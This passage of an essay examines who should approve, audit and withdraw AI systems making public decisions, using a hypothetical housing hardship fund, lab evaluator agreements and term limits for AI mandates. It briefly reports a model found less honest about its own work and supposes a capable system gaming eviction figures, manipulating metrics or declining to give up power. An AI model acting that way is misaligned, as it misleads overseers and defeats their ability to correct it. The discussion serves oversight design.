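| A citizens' assembly | A good deal, after several weekends on one question | Small for most members, large for any who rent | None, unless a law provides it |
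| Voters in a referendum | Little each, unless the campaign informs them | Everyone pays, but few need the fund | The strongest, though only on the question on the ballot |

The developer knows things that outsiders would struggle to find out. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its own work, and the public learned this because OpenAI disclosed it. But a firm that earns money from every town that uses its system has little reason to keep looking for faults once the results are good.

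The ministry has a similar problem. In Australia, the proposal that took Robodebt to cabinet also stated that the scheme needed no new law. Governments can keep their reviews secret, too. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the confidential framework the federal government uses to review frontier models, the most capable AI models. If a ministry reviewed its own system in secret, outsiders couldn't tell how strict the review was.

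Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, argues that whoever supervises a government's use of AI should be independent of the executive. He draws on the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who proposed a separate "control" branch of government with the power to audit, censure and impeach officials. Sun didn't trust a legislature with these powers, because a majority hostile to the president might overuse them and a friendly one might never use them. Taiwan adopted part of Sun's plan. For other countries, Bogiatzis-Gibbons would accept an agency whose board the legislature appoints and can remove only for good cause. He also warns that experts tend to share methods and career prospects, so their debates can leave out other people's concerns.

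Judges are independent, but they have to wait for a case and can answer only the question it raises. Wisconsin's justices learned little about how COMPAS worked, and Albania's justices never decided whether a machine may be a minister.

A hundred citizens chosen by lot could spend six weekends on the hardship fund, more time than most members of parliament would give it. But the experts who brief them could steer their judgement. To reduce this risk, Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests a secretariat drawn from several disciplines, or sessions in which experts answer adversarial questions about their values and interests.

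A referendum gives the result the most authority, but a yes-or-no question is a poor way to set the limits of a mandate. The government would probably also write the question, and support for machine decision-makers in surveys has ranged from under 4% to 51%, partly because of differences in wording.

### Dividing the work

None of the seven has both the knowledge and the standing, so it makes sense to divide the work. Experts would report on capability, and a body answerable to the people would decide whether the evidence is enough and for which mandate.

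In the hardship fund's case, the experts would report that after 840 decisions without a grave error, the true error rate could still be about 0.36%. At that rate, the system would make one or two grave errors a year in 35 towns, and about 17 if the minister extended it to 400. Parliament could reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second on the same evidence. Statisticians can estimate how many tenants the system might ruin, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide what number is acceptable.

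The experts' part of the work also involves value judgements. If only the loss of a home counts as a grave error, the system made none, but if a month without heating also counts, it may have made 30. An assessor who chooses the definition makes part of parliament's decision for it. Parliament should therefore define a grave error before the trial starts, after the assessor has explained how many trials each definition would require.

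Members of parliament might not read the assessor's report, or might support the system only because their party leader does. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would require specific legislation for each use, or range of uses, of predictive technology, so that a public body couldn't buy it the way it buys word-processing software. A bill would at least make the minister state the mandate in public, and the opposition could question the assessor before the vote. Parliament could also ask a citizens' assembly for advice and commit to answering in writing.

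It is less clear whether experts should be able to stop a system that parliament wants. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for a government agency that could block AI models posing unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He compares this to inspecting aircraft before they fly. The same power might be appropriate when a political AI system breaks a minimum standard that parliament has written into law, because whether it broke the standard is mostly a question of fact. Parliament could still overrule the experts by lowering the standard in an open vote.

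The power to block an AI system is much weaker than the power to approve one, because blocking leaves decisions with the people who already make them. But blocking a system does harm if those people make worse decisions than it would.

### What auditors check today

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits will be annual from 2028. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the part of the law on "frontier AI frameworks". These are safety rules that each developer writes for itself on subjects listed in the law, so a developer with undemanding rules could pass.

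The conditions for the auditors are stricter. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the governor's signature, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but may remove trade secrets and some other sensitive material.

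The same text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A system that lawfully set housing benefit too low for 100,000 families would not pose a catastrophic risk under this definition. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include many political decisions.

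Some evaluators now work inside the laboratories. Anthropic has given six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can tell readers if it thinks a removal was unjustified.

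Other arrangements are weaker. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

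OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

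Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies but has less force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it alongside Trump. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an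 independent committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

All these arrangements concern safety rather than fitness to govern. The accord's list of dangers includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other people's computers. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. A model could pass all these checks and still be a poor judge of how to divide a budget.

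Safety evaluators could still help a political assessor. A ministry would want to know whether the model behind its hardship fund hides its actions, and METR is much better placed to find out. But its findings may not apply to the ministry's use of the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a whole system or several interacting agents.

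### The Democracy Levels

An assessor can also examine how much say people have over decisions about AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale, the Democracy Levels, that measures how much power a "unilateral authority", such as a company's management, has handed to a democratic process. The idea comes partly from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which track how much control passes from driver to car.

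The table applies the scale to the renewal of the hardship fund system, with the minister as the authority and a citizens' assembly as the democratic process.

| Level | Who decides on renewal |
|---|---|
| L0 | The minister alone |
| L1 | The assembly makes recommendations, which the minister interprets |
| L2 | The assembly writes a decision that takes effect unless the minister vetoes or amends it under rules set beforehand |
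| L3 | The assembly's decision is binding |
| L4 | A binding assembly meets automatically when something specified happens, such as a 10% rise in evictions |
| L5 | Democratic bodies, checking one another, also decide when and how such assemblies take place |

A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants are ill-informed or unrepresentative. So they add a "system card", on which assessors record the quality of the process, the authority's ability to hand over power, and the public's trust, and then judge the highest level the process is ready for. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

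An assessor could use the scale to learn something about the standing of whoever approved an AI system, which a capability test can't show. The scale doesn't measure how well the system decides. A town could reach L5 and vote to keep an incompetent system, or stay at L0 under a minister who happened to choose a good one.

Ovadya and colleagues also allow a process to be binding only for a limited period, such as two years or until a model passes a particular benchmark. The second option is risky for political decisions. If a citizens' assembly's power over the hardship fund ended once the system scored 95% on a test, whoever wrote the test would decide when the citizens lost that power.

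### Who assesses the assessor?

A tenant who loses her case can ask who gave the assessor the right to approve the AI system. It may have been a regulator that got its powers from parliament. Parliament got its powers from voters, and an earlier parliament set the rules about who may vote. Nobody can trace this back to a first step that everyone agreed to.

Democracies manage without one because their institutions can correct one another. A court can overturn the regulator's decision, parliament can rewrite the regulator's powers, and voters can replace parliament. This works as long as each can tell when another has gone wrong.

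Rost describes a regress that would undermine this ability. Even people who judge a machine purely by its results need a way to measure them. If the machine is far more capable than its assessors, it may be the only one able to determine whether the measure is any good, so the assessors would need the machine's abilities to check the machine.

The number of court-ordered evictions, a seemingly sensible measure for the hardship fund, leaves out tenants who move out before their case reaches court. A system could therefore improve its figures by paying tenants just enough to leave early. An experienced housing officer would probably notice this. But a far more capable system might find hundreds of subtler gaps between the figures and real hardship, and perhaps no official would think to look for them.

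The regress is weaker where people can feel the harm themselves. A woman sleeping in her car doesn't need a better statistic to know that the fund has failed her, and an assessor can ask her. The regress is much stronger for a pension policy whose effects appear in 40 years, or for a foreign policy that may or may not have prevented a war.

One option is to judge the system only by outcomes that anyone can see. Rost suggests restricting a very capable system to areas where this is possible. But he warns that its decisions might change conditions so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and that it might learn to manipulate the figures. The five comparison towns help with the first problem. For the second, assessors could list 50 signs of hardship, from rent arrears to nights in a shelter, and judge the system on ten of them, chosen by lot after its term ends. For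 most systems, reducing hardship would be easier than faking 50 figures, though a far more capable one might manage both.

A second way is to use *other AI systems as assessors*. Checking a decision is often easier than making it, and Rost notes that weaker supervisors can already oversee stronger models to some extent.

Using several AI checkers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Three checkers that each miss 10% of grave errors would together miss only one in 1,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. But if half of each checker's misses came from a blind spot that all three shared, they would together miss about one in 20. Systems trained on similar data could easily share blind spots. Testers can measure this overlap by planting errors, but only errors they can think of. AI checkers can help judge capability, but they can't provide legitimacy, because someone still has to choose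 them and decide what to do when they disagree.

The third way is to keep *mandates small enough to check*. Three reviewers who each work 1,500 hours a year and spend nine hours on each decision can together examine 500 decisions a year, enough to cover every decision in 40 towns. In 400 towns they could examine about a tenth of the decisions, and if one decision in 1,000 were a grave error, they would find one about every two years.

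This is the most dependable of the three because it keeps the machine's work close to what the assessors understand, but it gives up whatever a wider mandate might have achieved. Small mandates can also add up. A city could approve 30 modest systems, for purposes such as bus fares, school places and parking, and find that machines made most of its decisions although nobody had voted for that.

A public register would help the council see how many AI systems it uses in total. Helsinki and Amsterdam already publish registers of their AI systems, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons found that many entries lacked even basic figures on accuracy. The council could debate the whole list once a year and set a limit on the number of systems.

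### Renewing and withdrawing authority

Rost recounts that the Senate of the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator in an emergency, for no more than six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to give the power back, and would have suffered if he had kept it.

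A machine may have none of these reasons to give up power, so the end of its term shouldn't depend on its cooperation. The treasury's payment system could stop accepting the machine's instructions on a fixed date unless parliament had voted to renew its term. Officials would need a plan to take over on that date, because otherwise members might renew a bad system just to keep payments going.

The right length of term depends on how fast evidence arrives. The hardship fund produced 840 decisions in two years, but a system that sets the national budget would produce only two. A longer term would provide more evidence, but it would also give a bad system more time to do damage. A term of any length is therefore poorly suited to decisions that are both rare and important.

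Parliament also needs a way to withdraw authority early. The governing party may not want to admit a mistake, so a minority should be able to demand a review. Rost describes a European Union rule of this kind. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object that a proposed law oversteps the EU's role, the European Commission must reconsider it, but may then go ahead anyway. Twelve parliaments used the rule in 2012. The Commission withdrew its proposal, but said this was because member governments did not support the proposal.

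The rule would need to be stronger for a machine. A third of members could suspend the system for a month, during which officials would run the fund and the whole parliament would vote on the system's future. Limiting this to once a year would stop opponents from repeatedly suspending a good system.

Switching a system off doesn't undo its effects. Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes an error-prone fraud detection system in Kentucky that the authorities eventually withdrew. By then automation had reduced the skills of the state's social workers, and this loss remained.

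A majority might want to make a system hard to remove, for example because it fears that a future government would spend the hardship fund on a tax cut just before an election. Parliaments already bind their successors to some extent, by signing treaties, borrowing money for 30 years and adopting constitutions that only a two-thirds vote can change.

A country can usually leave a treaty, though leaving has consequences, and many constitutional rules protect the ability of later majorities to choose, for instance by guaranteeing elections. But an AI system that later majorities can't easily remove takes choices away from them. In a country with 50 million adults where 700,000 people turn 18 each year, after 36 years about half the electorate would have been too young to vote on the original decision. Asking them whether to keep the system would do little harm, because they can renew it if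 they like it.

A fixed term would address most of the worry about the tax cut. Many countries protect the head of their central bank from dismissal for several years, and parliament could protect the system in the same way, unless it broke its mandate or failed a minimum standard. After that, removing the system should not require a larger majority than the one that installed it. Otherwise, a fund handed over by 52% of members might stay under the system's control even if 60% later voted to take it back.

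Even a unanimous vote to remove the system would achieve little at first if the ministry had no experienced housing officers left to take over.
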